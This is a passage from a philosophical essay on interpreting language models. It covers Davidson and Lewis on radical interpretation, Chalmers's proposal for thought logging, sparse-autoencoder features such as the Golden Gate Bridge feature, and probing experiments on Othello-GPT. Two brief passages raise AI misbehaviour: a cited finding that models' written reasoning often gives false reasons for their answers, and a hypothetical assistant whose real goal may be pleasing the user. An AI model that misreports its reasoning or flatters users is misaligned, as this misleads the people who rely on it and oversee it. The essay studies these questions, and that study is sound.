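According to Koťátko, the debate produced no further condition on the formal theory that would exclude all such theorems. Davidson and others instead made the truth theory part of a wider theory of interpretation. A theorem now had to help make sense of what speakers say and do, when combined with hypotheses about their beliefs and intentions. This requirement excludes the altered axiom for a speaker who has never heard of Tokyo, since she can't have beliefs about it. For a speaker who has heard of Tokyo, the extra clause makes no difference to anything she does,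 and an interpreter would drop it because a simpler interpretation explains as much. For a language model, internal evidence might also support dropping the clause, if nothing in the model connected with Tokyo helps to produce its answers about Paris.

### Lewis and the physical facts about Karl

Lewis (1974), replying to Davidson in a paper also called *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter far more evidence than Davidson did. The interpreter knows every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his brain and his history, and must work out from these facts what he believes, desires and means. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* explains that she may not use any facts about Karl's mental life or the meanings of his words, because these are what she is trying to discover.

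Lewis wanted to know Karl's attitudes both in Karl's words and in ours. In his example, the interpreter should find out whether Karl could use the Pig Latin sentence "ownsnay isyay itewhay" to express something he believes, and also whether he believes that snow is white.

Lewis proposed that an interpreter work out Karl's beliefs and desires first and his language afterwards. Under Lewis's principle of charity, she should attribute to Karl the beliefs that someone with Karl's evidence and upbringing ought to have, which may include mistakes. A second principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. After finding beliefs and desires that satisfy both principles, she looks for a language in which what Karl says is usually true according to his own beliefs.

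Davidson's interpreter could talk to Block's imaginary machine for an hour without discovering that it only searched a list, whereas Lewis's interpreter would know this from the start. But this knowledge would change her interpretation only if one of her principles made it relevant. Her principles of charity and good reasons seem to concern mainly Karl's history and actions, so access to his brain doesn't by itself make his internal organisation relevant.

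Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically. His statement would have been right if Karl were unique, but Karl belongs to a kind with many members. If a stroke leaves Karl unable to speak or move, for example, the interpreter can consider what similar brain states do in other people. A language model's kind is less clear. It could be all the copies of that model, all models of the same design, or even the people who wrote the training text, and an interpreter might reach different conclusions depending on which she chose.

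### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers classifies Davidson's project as behavioural interpretation, along with Quine's work on translation and Daniel Dennett's work on how we explain minds. He calls Lewis's project physical interpretation, and adds a third kind, computational interpretation, which starts from a network's structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. Lewis didn't think anyone could interpret Karl in practice, because nobody knows enough about a living brain. But researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about an artificial network.

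The aim is to explain a system by its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Much interpretability research instead produces lists of the concepts active in a model, and Chalmers argues these lists aren't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete proposition can play different roles. A system that believes members of some group often fail to get loans is very different from one that has this as a goal.

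Lists also leave out which concepts belong together. In a text where Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Japan, a list of the four names doesn't show who lives where. Chalmers describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe to find people's names in a model's activity and another to find countries. A third probe matched the names to the countries, so together the probes could produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers finds this suggestive, though the method could find only the kinds of proposition the researchers had chosen in advance.

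He challenges researchers to build a system for thought logging, which would record another system's attitudes over time. His simple example is a program playing chess, whose log might read roughly as follows:

- Goal: to win the game.
- Judgement: moving the queen to f8 will win (credence 0.8).
- Goal: to move the queen to f8.
- Action: moving the queen to f8.

A credence is a degree of belief, so the program's degree of belief that the move will win is 80 per cent. The log would explain the move by recording the program's reason for it. In a more ambitious version, each entry would also identify the internal mechanism responsible.

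Chalmers thinks it arguable that a system that believes one thing also believes every "either … or" statement that includes it, in which case a complete log is impossible. He suggests recording only active attitudes, which would show up in a network's current activity, and leaving out the standing beliefs stored in its weights. Alternatively, people could search for the attitudes that interest them.

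Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may be an unreliable log. Chalmers cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) suggesting that it often gives false reasons for a model's answer. Most other current methods look for states that resemble beliefs, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals.

A logger would also need a theory of what makes an internal state a belief or a goal with a particular content, and Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete one. He avoids disputes about whether machines have minds by allowing for generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. On this view, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of raising it to 70. This is convenient for engineers, but if a thermostat can have generalised attitudes, a log of them doesn't show that a model understands anything.

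### Patterns that are real

Davidson and Lewis described how to find out what someone believes and means. Interpretivism is the view that to have beliefs and meanings is to be correctly interpretable as having them. An interpretivist who starts from behaviour alone can say that a successful mapping of a model's behaviour to meanings leaves nothing out, because there is no further fact about what the model understands.

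Dennett's version begins with the intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. The observer then predicts that the system will act on those beliefs to pursue its goals. Dennett answered the objection that this is only a useful way of talking by arguing that the patterns the stance picks out are real, even if nothing inside the system corresponds neatly to each belief.

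The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life provides a simple comparison. Squares on a grid switch on or off each turn, depending on how many of their neighbours are on. One arrangement of five squares, called a glider, reappears every four turns, one square further along a diagonal. We could find out where a glider will be after 400 turns on a 200 by 200 grid by applying the rules to all 40,000 squares 400 times, which takes 16 million steps. Or we could divide 400 by 4 and conclude that it will have moved 100 squares along the diagonal, provided nothing gets in its way. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but someone who ignored gliders would miss a real regularity.

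Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend a similar view of grammar in language models. They hold that linguistic theory describes real patterns in how people and models use language, even where its relationship to the underlying mechanisms is unclear. In a commentary on an earlier paper, Nefdt and Ladyman had objected that the comparison with the Game of Life was backwards, because its simple rules produce complicated patterns, whereas linguists propose elegant theories of something complicated. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in their heads that consistently corresponds to this belief. Attributing the belief to them is still useful for predicting what they will say.

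Internal evidence is still relevant on their view. Millière, another commentator, thinks they understate what mechanistic interpretability could reveal about how models solve linguistic tasks. They share his enthusiasm but doubt that the answers will be as clean as he hopes. They argue that if competence required a circuit that computed a linguistic rule exactly, neither brains nor large networks would be competent.

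The Clock and Pizza networks give some support to both sides. Both networks add, and this is a real pattern, but we need their algorithms to explain where they have trouble, much as we need the rules of the Game of Life to know what happens when a glider hits something.

### Applying the idea to language models

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France. They then assume that some mental capacities require others. Roughly, a system that answers a question must have understood it and have some view about the answer, and a system that answers on purpose must have a goal. From these observations and assumptions, they conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions.

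Cappelen and Dever say that their argument doesn't presuppose functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. They also deny that mechanistic interpretability can help us discover a model's mental states. Like Millière and Buckner, they reject the argument that a model is just autocomplete, since a model can be more than a text predictor, just as Michael Jordan is more than a basketball player. A more careful critic might claim that text prediction explains everything a model does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has accepted that the model understands them. If it doesn't, she has assumed that the model doesn't understand them, which is what she set out to prove.

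A sceptic could make a similar complaint about their starting point, since she accepts only that ChatGPT produced the word "Paris", which a recording could also do. The best reason to treat ChatGPT differently is that it can answer follow-up questions, correct itself and use the answer in a new task. If we rely on that reason, the argument depends on the interpretivist's test of whether the whole interpretation fits ChatGPT's behaviour.

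Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are more cautious. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they ask whether models have robust internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They consider both interpretivism and representationalism, which requires a believer to have suitable internal representations. They leave open whether models have the kind of beliefs and desires involved in complex plans. A chatbot that only produces text gives limited evidence about this. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing working code for a user, may need goals of their own.

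Koťátko tries to describe what models do without using words like "believe" and "intend". He uses Davidson's example of Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. For Davidson, her words mean what she intended them to mean, as long as her listeners understand them that way. Koťátko describes how a language model could arrive at the same interpretation. It would assign very low probabilities to "derangement" and "epitaphs" at that point in a conversation about poetry, find probable words, and substitute the ones most similar to hers.

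Koťátko then applies the same kind of description to people. In routine conversation, one sentence may simply trigger the next, and the speaker may want only to keep the talk going. He concludes that communicative intentions are not a promising way to distinguish all human communication from what models do. His argument is a useful warning against assuming that every human remark has a carefully formed intention behind it. But he describes only a possible procedure, and it would take an experiment to show that any model uses it. An interpretivist could also accept the procedure and say that "the model worked out what she meant" describes what this procedure shares with other ways of reaching the same result.

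### Several interpretations of the same behaviour

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains Quine's conclusion that no expression has a uniquely correct translation, meaning or reference. A more careful version of the swapped toy theory illustrates this. In this version, Paris and Tokyo are each other's partners, and everything else is its own partner. "Paris" refers to Tokyo and "Tokyo" refers to Paris, but "is in France" is true of a thing if and only if its partner is in France. "Paris is in France" is then true if and only if Tokyo's partner is in France. Since Tokyo's partner is Paris, the sentence is true under exactly the same conditions as before.

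The same method works for "is a capital". Unlike the earlier swapped theory, the resulting theory would still give the right results if Tokyo had been in Korea, so no evidence about when speakers hold sentences true can rule it out.

Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate in this way and thought it harmless. We can record the same temperature as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is more correct. Two theories of meaning could likewise assign different references to a speaker's words and still record the same facts about the speaker. Lewis was less willing to accept rival interpretations. He wrote that if someone proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect but seriously different solutions, this would only show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

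Lewis's confidence seems reasonable in this case, because "Paris" has a history of use that connects it with Paris and not with Tokyo. But to use this fact, an interpreter also needs the principle that such connections determine reference, and she can't get that principle from any amount of recorded behaviour or computation.

A more practical problem arises when two interpretations fit everything a system has done so far but predict different behaviour in future. An assistant that always reports mistakes in its code might have the goal of producing correct code, or the goal of pleasing a user who likes to hear about mistakes. Davidson's analogy with temperature scales doesn't help here, because the difference between the two goals matters. A tester could try to find out which goal the assistant has by giving it a user who hates bad news. If she couldn't run this test safely, a reliable thought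 log would be valuable.

### Interpretable because of other people

Readers can work out what Hamlet believes about his father's death and what he wants to do about it, and use this to explain what he says. This interpretation works, even though a copy of the play has no beliefs, because Shakespeare wrote lines that make sense for a person in Hamlet's position. A language model trained to continue human writing may be interpretable for a similar reason, in that its sentences fit together because the sentences people wrote do.

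This weakens the evidence that charity relies on. When Kurt's use of "Es regnet" matches the weather, the interpreter learns something about Kurt. But if training makes a model write as people do, we should expect it to agree with them about Paris whether or not it believes anything, so the agreement is poor evidence that it does.

An interpretivist can reply that it doesn't matter where a system's abilities came from. Children also learn to talk by copying adults. The copy of *Hamlet* fails the interpretivist's test because it can't respond to anything, while a model can handle requests nobody has made before. Chalmers adds that developers usually train models further in ways that reward true answers, and that even predicting text well may require mostly true beliefs about the world.

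*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses how models sometimes introduce new names for new things, which is difficult to explain as borrowing from human writers. For example, an assistant might create a file, call it "harbour_notes" and refer to it by that name from then on. Nobody had used the name for that file before, so it can't have inherited its reference from earlier writers. If the model has beliefs and intentions, a simple explanation is that it intended the name to refer to the file. Interpretivism allows this explanation without requiring the model to be conscious. The case isn't conclusive, since philosophers disagree about how new names get their reference even when people introduce them, and the user's understanding of the name may partly determine what it refers to.

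Imitation also makes it harder to say whose beliefs an interpretation describes. If a user asks a model to play someone who thinks the earth is flat, it may argue for this consistently, yet give the earth's circumference in another conversation. Each set of answers makes sense alone, but the two contradict each other. Chalmers looks for stability. If a model gives the same answer however people ask, this suggests a belief, even if the answer is wrong. A model whose answer depends on the prompt may have no definite belief, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing when it occurs in people.

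An interpreter could often distinguish a model's beliefs from the roles it plays by comparing many conversations, without looking inside the model. This would fail only if the model played the same role in all of them. Someone who interprets systems purely by their behaviour would have to say that a role the model never drops, and never would drop, does not count as a role. An interpreter with access to the computation could disagree if, for instance, she found a separate record of the earth's shape that the model never used in its answers, but she would first have to show that the record was about the earth.

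## What labels on internal features explain

To show that a record inside a model is about the earth, an interpreter has to assign a meaning to part of the model's internal activity, not only to its words. Working inside the model helps because she can alter a state and see which answers change. But she still has to decide what the state stands for, and why it stands for that rather than something else.

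### How a feature gets its name

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic looked for features inside the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. They assumed that the model represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal activity, and that it fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions almost at right angles to one another. If so, single neurons are a poor guide to what the model represents. The neurons they sampled were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

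To find the directions, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that copies the model's activity by way of a long list of features. It works in two steps:

1. An encoder takes the vector x that the model has for a token halfway through its layers, and calculates a strength fᵢ(x) for each feature i. Strengths are never negative, and most are zero.
2. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant vector b, to produce the copy x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

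If each direction has length 1, training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² measures the error in the autoencoder's copy of the vector. The rest of the formula penalises the use of features, with a weight λ that the researchers choose, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from only a few features.

The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but about 65 per cent were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active for any one token. The autoencoder's reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, so the features leave up to 35 per cent unexplained.

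A researcher who trains a probe decides in advance what to look for, whereas an autoencoder produces numbered directions that people name afterwards. Feature 31,164,353 was most active in texts that mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues named it after the bridge and then tested the name in several ways.

The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well about a thousand texts that activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature fitted its name, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). The texts that activated the feature most strongly fitted well. It was harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up. As a basic check, the researchers tested the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and in each case this feature was on average the most active of all. It was also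 active for pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal strength, the model they were studying began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers to questions.

Naming a feature can take several attempts. One feature was active when a Python program contained the misspelt variable "rihgt". It was also active for the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not when "rihgt" appeared in ordinary English, which ruled out Python and typing errors in general as labels. The feature was active when a program divided by zero too, so the researchers concluded that it stood for errors in code. When they raised its strength, the model wrote an error message for a correct program. When they gave the model a faulty program and set the feature to a large negative value, the model gave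 the output that the program would have produced without the fault.

### The label as an axiom

In a public account of this work, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* calls feature 31,164,353 "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge". The tests support a weaker claim, which has the same form as an axiom of the toy theory:

Feature 31,164,353 stands for the Golden Gate Bridge.

The label on the bridge feature is modest, like the label "square" on the imagined feature for square things. It doesn't explain what it is for the model to have the concept of the bridge, or even show that the model has it. The comparison with a modest theory is an inference from the experiments, and Templeton and colleagues don't make it.

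The evidence for the label covers more than the label itself does. The scores from Claude 3 Opus concern when the feature is active, and the experiments that changed its strength concern what happens as a result. These correspond to Dummett's two parts of use, so together they look like the beginning of a full-blooded theory.

But a state that is active whenever the bridge comes up is no more than a trained response to the right thing, like the infant's "Doggie". Claiming to be a bridge doesn't show that a speaker has the concept of one either. It would be more informative to raise the feature slightly while the model read about an unnamed bridge, and see whether it concluded that the bridge was in San Francisco and crossed a strait, with its other conclusions unchanged. A theorist would still have to say which of these conclusions a thinker must be able to draw to have the concept, and no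 experiment on the feature could settle that.

The label may also be wrong about most of the feature's activity. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues report that the feature activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. They suggest that the strength might reflect how confident the model is that the text concerns the bridge, or how closely a topic is related to it. They also suggest that the autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, or that the label might be slightly inaccurate.

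Defenders of these labels point out that a feature affects the model's behaviour most when it is most active, and that its label is accurate in those cases. This is a fair reply for someone who wants to control the model, but it doesn't settle what the feature stands for. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active for a text about Alcatraz, the model may be mistaking the prison for the bridge, or the feature may stand for something wider that includes both.

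### Information, use and error

To choose between these possibilities, we need to know what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and turns each into an experiment. A pattern of activity represents a property of the input, such as whether a subject is singular, if:

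1. the pattern carries information about the property;
2. the system uses this information to perform its task;
3. the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

The amount of information that activity h carries about a property Z is how much h reduces our uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty before we look at the activity, and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. If half of all subjects are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. A probe's average loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the truth, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains. So if a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activity carries at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular.

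Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it, because almost anything carries some information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

The ripples fail the condition of use because the pond does nothing with the information. An experimenter can test for use by removing only that information. Harding considers a model that is given "The man with the children" and assigns a probability of 99 per cent to "is" and 1 per cent to "are". If the model uses information about grammatical number, removing it should bring the two closer to 50 per cent each. If the model switches to "was" instead, with "was" still 99 times as likely as "were", the experimenter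 has damaged something else. Lasri and colleagues ran a test of this kind on grammatical number.

The third condition matters because researchers also want to explain a model's mistakes. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, supposedly because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. An experimenter can test this by changing the model's activity so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model had misrepresented the word, it should now be more likely to accept the sentence.

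The theory that a state stands for whatever it carries information about can't allow for mistakes. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue that applies this old philosophical problem to interpretability, describes a state that is active for horses and sometimes for a cow seen at night. We would like to say that the state stands for horses and is wrong about the cow. But it carries information about both, so on this theory it stands for "horse or cow at night" and is never wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is a horse only if that thing is a horse, so information can never be false.

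The dialogue considers an answer based on function. A heart is for pumping blood even when it fails to, because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. Similarly, a state in a network might be for detecting horses because training selected it for that, even if it is sometimes active for cows. On this view, a researcher would have to study how training shaped the state, as well as what it does now, to find out what it represents.

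This account is harder to apply to a language model. Training shaped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to help predict text, and weak activity on a text about Alcatraz may help predict words like "ferry" and "bay". If so, the feature is working as it should, and the account gives no reason to call its activity a mistake.

A reader of the dialogue proposed looking at predictions instead. Someone who takes a cow for a horse at night expects to see a horse when she switches on a torch, and then discovers her mistake. If she thought brown hair and black and white patches equally likely, her state might stand for "horse or cow at night". Predictions could also test what the feature stands for. If raising it slightly makes the model attribute the bridge's length or colour to Alcatraz, the feature stands for the bridge, and its weak activity can mislead the model. If raising it only makes words about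 San Francisco more likely, the feature has a wider meaning, at least at that strength.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's third condition because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success at a particular task. A sailor who believes that the sun goes round the earth can navigate well using that belief. This shows that error doesn't always explain failure. But the possibility of error also distinguishes a state that stands for horses from one that stands for "horse or cow at night", and we need that distinction before we can label a feature.

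Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. They are relative to a task that the researcher specifies, which lets the researcher avoid the dispute over whether a model's states have any meaning independently of us. The conditions therefore can't settle the disagreement between Bender and Koller and their critics.

### A network that learned a board game

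Researchers have applied these ideas most fully to a network that produces moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs, and the enclosed discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, such as "A4", and learned to predict the next one. Each square was an arbitrary symbol, and the input did not describe the board, colours or rules.

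On new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. It had not simply memorised the games, since another copy, trained without any games that started with one of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences that were not in its training data.

Probes were trained to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activity, to test whether that activity contained information about the board. The most accurate probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of squares when trained on a network with random weights, so the first probe's accuracy didn't come from computing the position itself from the list of moves. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activity, were wrong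 about at least 20 per cent of squares even on the trained network.

To test whether the network used its record of the board, the experimenters altered its activity until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour. Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because this encloses the white disc. If the network relies on its record of the row, and an experimenter changes the white disc to black in that record, the move should no longer count as legal unless another line allows it.

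The network's predictions changed as expected. For each altered position, Li and colleagues compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. In 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if it had kept its predictions for the unaltered board. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is particularly impressive because the network could not have learned what to do in those positions from any transcript.

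The interventions also seem to meet the condition that the network can misrepresent the board, since it went on to play moves that were legal on the board it represented but illegal on the real one. Harding's own test would start from mistakes the network makes without intervention. A version that Li's group trained on championship games would suit that test better, because its top-ranked move was illegal about 5 per cent of the time. An experimenter could correct the network's record of the board in those cases and see whether the moves became legal. If they did, the error would lie in that record, and if not, in how the network applied the rules.

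### Black and white, or mine and yours

The 2022 probes seemed to show that the network represents which discs are black and which are white in a non-linear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation in the same network. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. These probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75 per cent.

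The two descriptions are equivalent for anyone who knows whose turn it is. When black is about to move, "mine" means black, and one move later it means white. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, because neither fact alone determines the colour. A linear probe can't combine facts in this way, which explains why the earlier probes had to be more complex.

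Nanda and colleagues could now change a disc in the network's record of the board by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer, in the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed one. They also found components of the network that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. These components are independent evidence for the labels "mine" and "yours", because they show how the network builds its record of the board.

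In Othello, a player who thinks of a disc as "mine" wants to keep it, because the player with more discs at the end wins. A network trained on random legal moves has learned nothing about winning. It uses the feature labelled "mine" to compute which squares are open to the current player, so "discs of the colour about to move" would be a more accurate label.

A full-blooded theory is easier to imagine for "mine" in Othello than for almost any word of English. The rules specify when a disc belongs to the player about to move and how this affects which moves are legal. For a network that only produces legal moves, there is little else to the use of "mine", and the experiments confirm much of this account. An account of the Golden Gate Bridge feature would have to cover travel, engineering, photographs and suicide, among other things. Success with Othello therefore gives little reason to expect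 that features of a language model will be as easy to explain.

Even for Othello-GPT, the board is only part of the explanation. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common as the board fills up. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet changing the network's record of the board late in the game still changes its predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda's group suggests that the network contains several circuits that predict legal moves. A researcher could find one of them, confirm with every test that the network uses it, and still misunderstand how the network usually predicts late moves.

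The finding that such networks learn the board holds across several models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that different models had learned similar features. But Millière and Buckner warn against generalising from the game to the world. Networks tend to rely on shortcuts until these stop improving their predictions. Text may not contain enough information, or training may not create enough pressure, for a model to learn how the world works in the same way.

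### Letting a model write the labels

People can't label millions of features by hand, so researchers also use models to describe them. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use each explanation to predict how active the feature or neuron would be in other texts. Its predictions were much better for the features. An explanation scores well on this test if it correctly describes the circumstances in which a feature is active. It doesn't have to describe the consequences of that activity, though Dummett counted both circumstances and consequences as part of use.

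Other methods translate a vector into words without using a list of features. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) takes a vector produced while a model processes one text and inserts it while the model processes a second prompt, so that the model describes what the vector stands for. For example, a researcher might take the vector for "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, insert it as the last name in a list of names and short descriptions, and let the model complete the description. The experiments included using a larger model to describe a smaller model's vectors, and correcting errors on questions that take several steps to answer.

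Sentences can show how concepts fit together, which Chalmers found missing from lists of active concepts. But a model that describes a vector in fluent sentences may add much that isn't in the vector. If it writes "an iron tower in Paris", the location may come from the vector, or the model may have identified the tower and added the location from what it learned in training. An experimenter could start by changing the location in the vector and checking whether both the description and the original model's answers change with it.

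A translation of a model's internal states into sentences is also a behavioural specification, but it describes the internal states rather than the outputs. Someone still has to understand the sentences. When the translator is itself a language model, any doubts about whether its words mean anything to it also apply to the translation, though the translation can still be useful to a human reader.

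### How many explanations fit one network

Quine's question about how speakers divide the sentence ABC also arises for networks, but an experimenter can look inside a network for the answer. A network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, could get the same total by working out a + b and then adding c, or by working out b + c and then adding a.

The experimenter runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and again on 4, 5, 9. She suspects that a group of neurons holds a + b, which is 9 in the second run. If she is right, copying the activity of those neurons into the first run should make the network answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the neurons hold b + c instead, she will have copied 14, and the answer should be 1 + 14 = 15.

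This is an example of causal abstraction, a framework that Millière and Buckner see as a way to understand mechanistic interpretability in general. The researcher matches each step of a simple algorithm to a group of the network's components and chooses a rule for translating the states of those components into the algorithm's values. She then makes corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network. If the network's results, once translated, always match the algorithm's, the algorithm counts as a high-level description of what the network does.

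The framework seems to answer Quine, as long as only one algorithm passes the test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) checks whether only one does, using networks small enough to examine every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tried two common strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry it out.

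Neither method led to a unique explanation. Several circuits in the same network reproduced its behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the network's causal structure, and a single algorithm could match it in different parts of the network. The experiment shows that passing the usual tests doesn't rule out rival explanations. It doesn't show how many rivals an explanation of a large language model would have, because such a complete search would be impossible on one.

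Some of these rival explanations are harmless. If a network does the same job twice, as in the late stages of Othello, two circuits can both be correct descriptions of part of it. Rival algorithms are a more serious problem because they differ in what the network computes on the way to its answer. Méloux's group suggests that the choice of explanation may not matter if the goal is only to predict or control the network. Finding out what the network understands requires stricter criteria for choosing an explanation.

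Most researchers use linear translations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if any translation is allowed, any network can match any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions, one of which is that the network's activity remains different for different inputs.

If every input produces a distinct pattern of activity in the network, a sufficiently complicated translation can identify the input from that pattern and look up the value the algorithm would have at that point. For the network that adds three numbers, one such translation would read a + b from the neurons and another would read b + c. Like Block's machine, the translation has an entry for every case, so the algorithm is in that list rather than in the network.

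Sutter's group also showed this with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The untrained models couldn't do the task, but with flexible enough translations, the results of interventions matched an algorithm for it 100 per cent of the time.

Restricting the translation is one way to avoid such empty matches. Harding proposes that a probe should be linear and the smallest of its type that performs equally well, so that it reads the activity in a way the rest of the network plausibly could. On this view, the labels "mine" and "yours" are better than "black" and "white" because a linear probe can read them.

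The restriction needs its own justification. There is evidence that networks represent many things linearly, but Millière and Buckner point out that they may also use non-linear representations. A researcher who uses only linear probes may miss these, but allowing complicated probes risks finding things that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Harding treats her restrictions as provisional, to be revised as researchers learn more about how particular models work.

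Comparing results with those from an untrained network is another safeguard. When Li's group used their more complex probes on a network with random weights, the probes did badly, so their success on Othello-GPT depended on what the network had learned. The flexible translations that Sutter's group used would have failed this comparison, because they worked just as well on untrained networks. Passing it doesn't rule out other explanations, since the probes for black and white passed and Nanda's group still found a simpler description.

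None of these restrictions helps with the kind of ambiguity that Quine found in reference. As in the theory where "Paris" and Tokyo are partners, someone could relabel the Golden Gate Bridge feature as standing for the partner of some other landmark, adjust the labels of the features that interact with it, and predict the same results from every intervention. We reject the new labels because they are perverse, and because the feature's activity originally depended on texts that people wrote about the bridge. That dependence is a fact about the model's history, which nobody could discover by examining its circuits alone.

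## Internal mechanisms as evidence of understanding

Labels on a language model's circuits are not evidence of understanding unless we have some idea of what understanding is. Engineers can label every circuit in a pocket calculator, and nobody concludes from this that the calculator understands arithmetic. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) try to say what understanding is. They argue that interpretability findings make it hard to maintain that language models merely imitate patterns in text, but only when combined with a theory of understanding.

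Their theory starts from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. Someone who has memorised the dates of a war knows many facts about it, but begins to understand it when she sees how one event led to another. If this is right, researchers should look inside a model for structures that connect things it could have handled separately. Block's imaginary machine has none, because nothing connects the conversations on its list.

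### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels, each of which depends on a different internal organisation:

1. Conceptual understanding connects the many ways in which one thing can appear in a text or picture. It requires a feature that is active for all of them and affects what the model does.
2. State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It requires links between features and, for facts that change, a record that the model updates as it reads.
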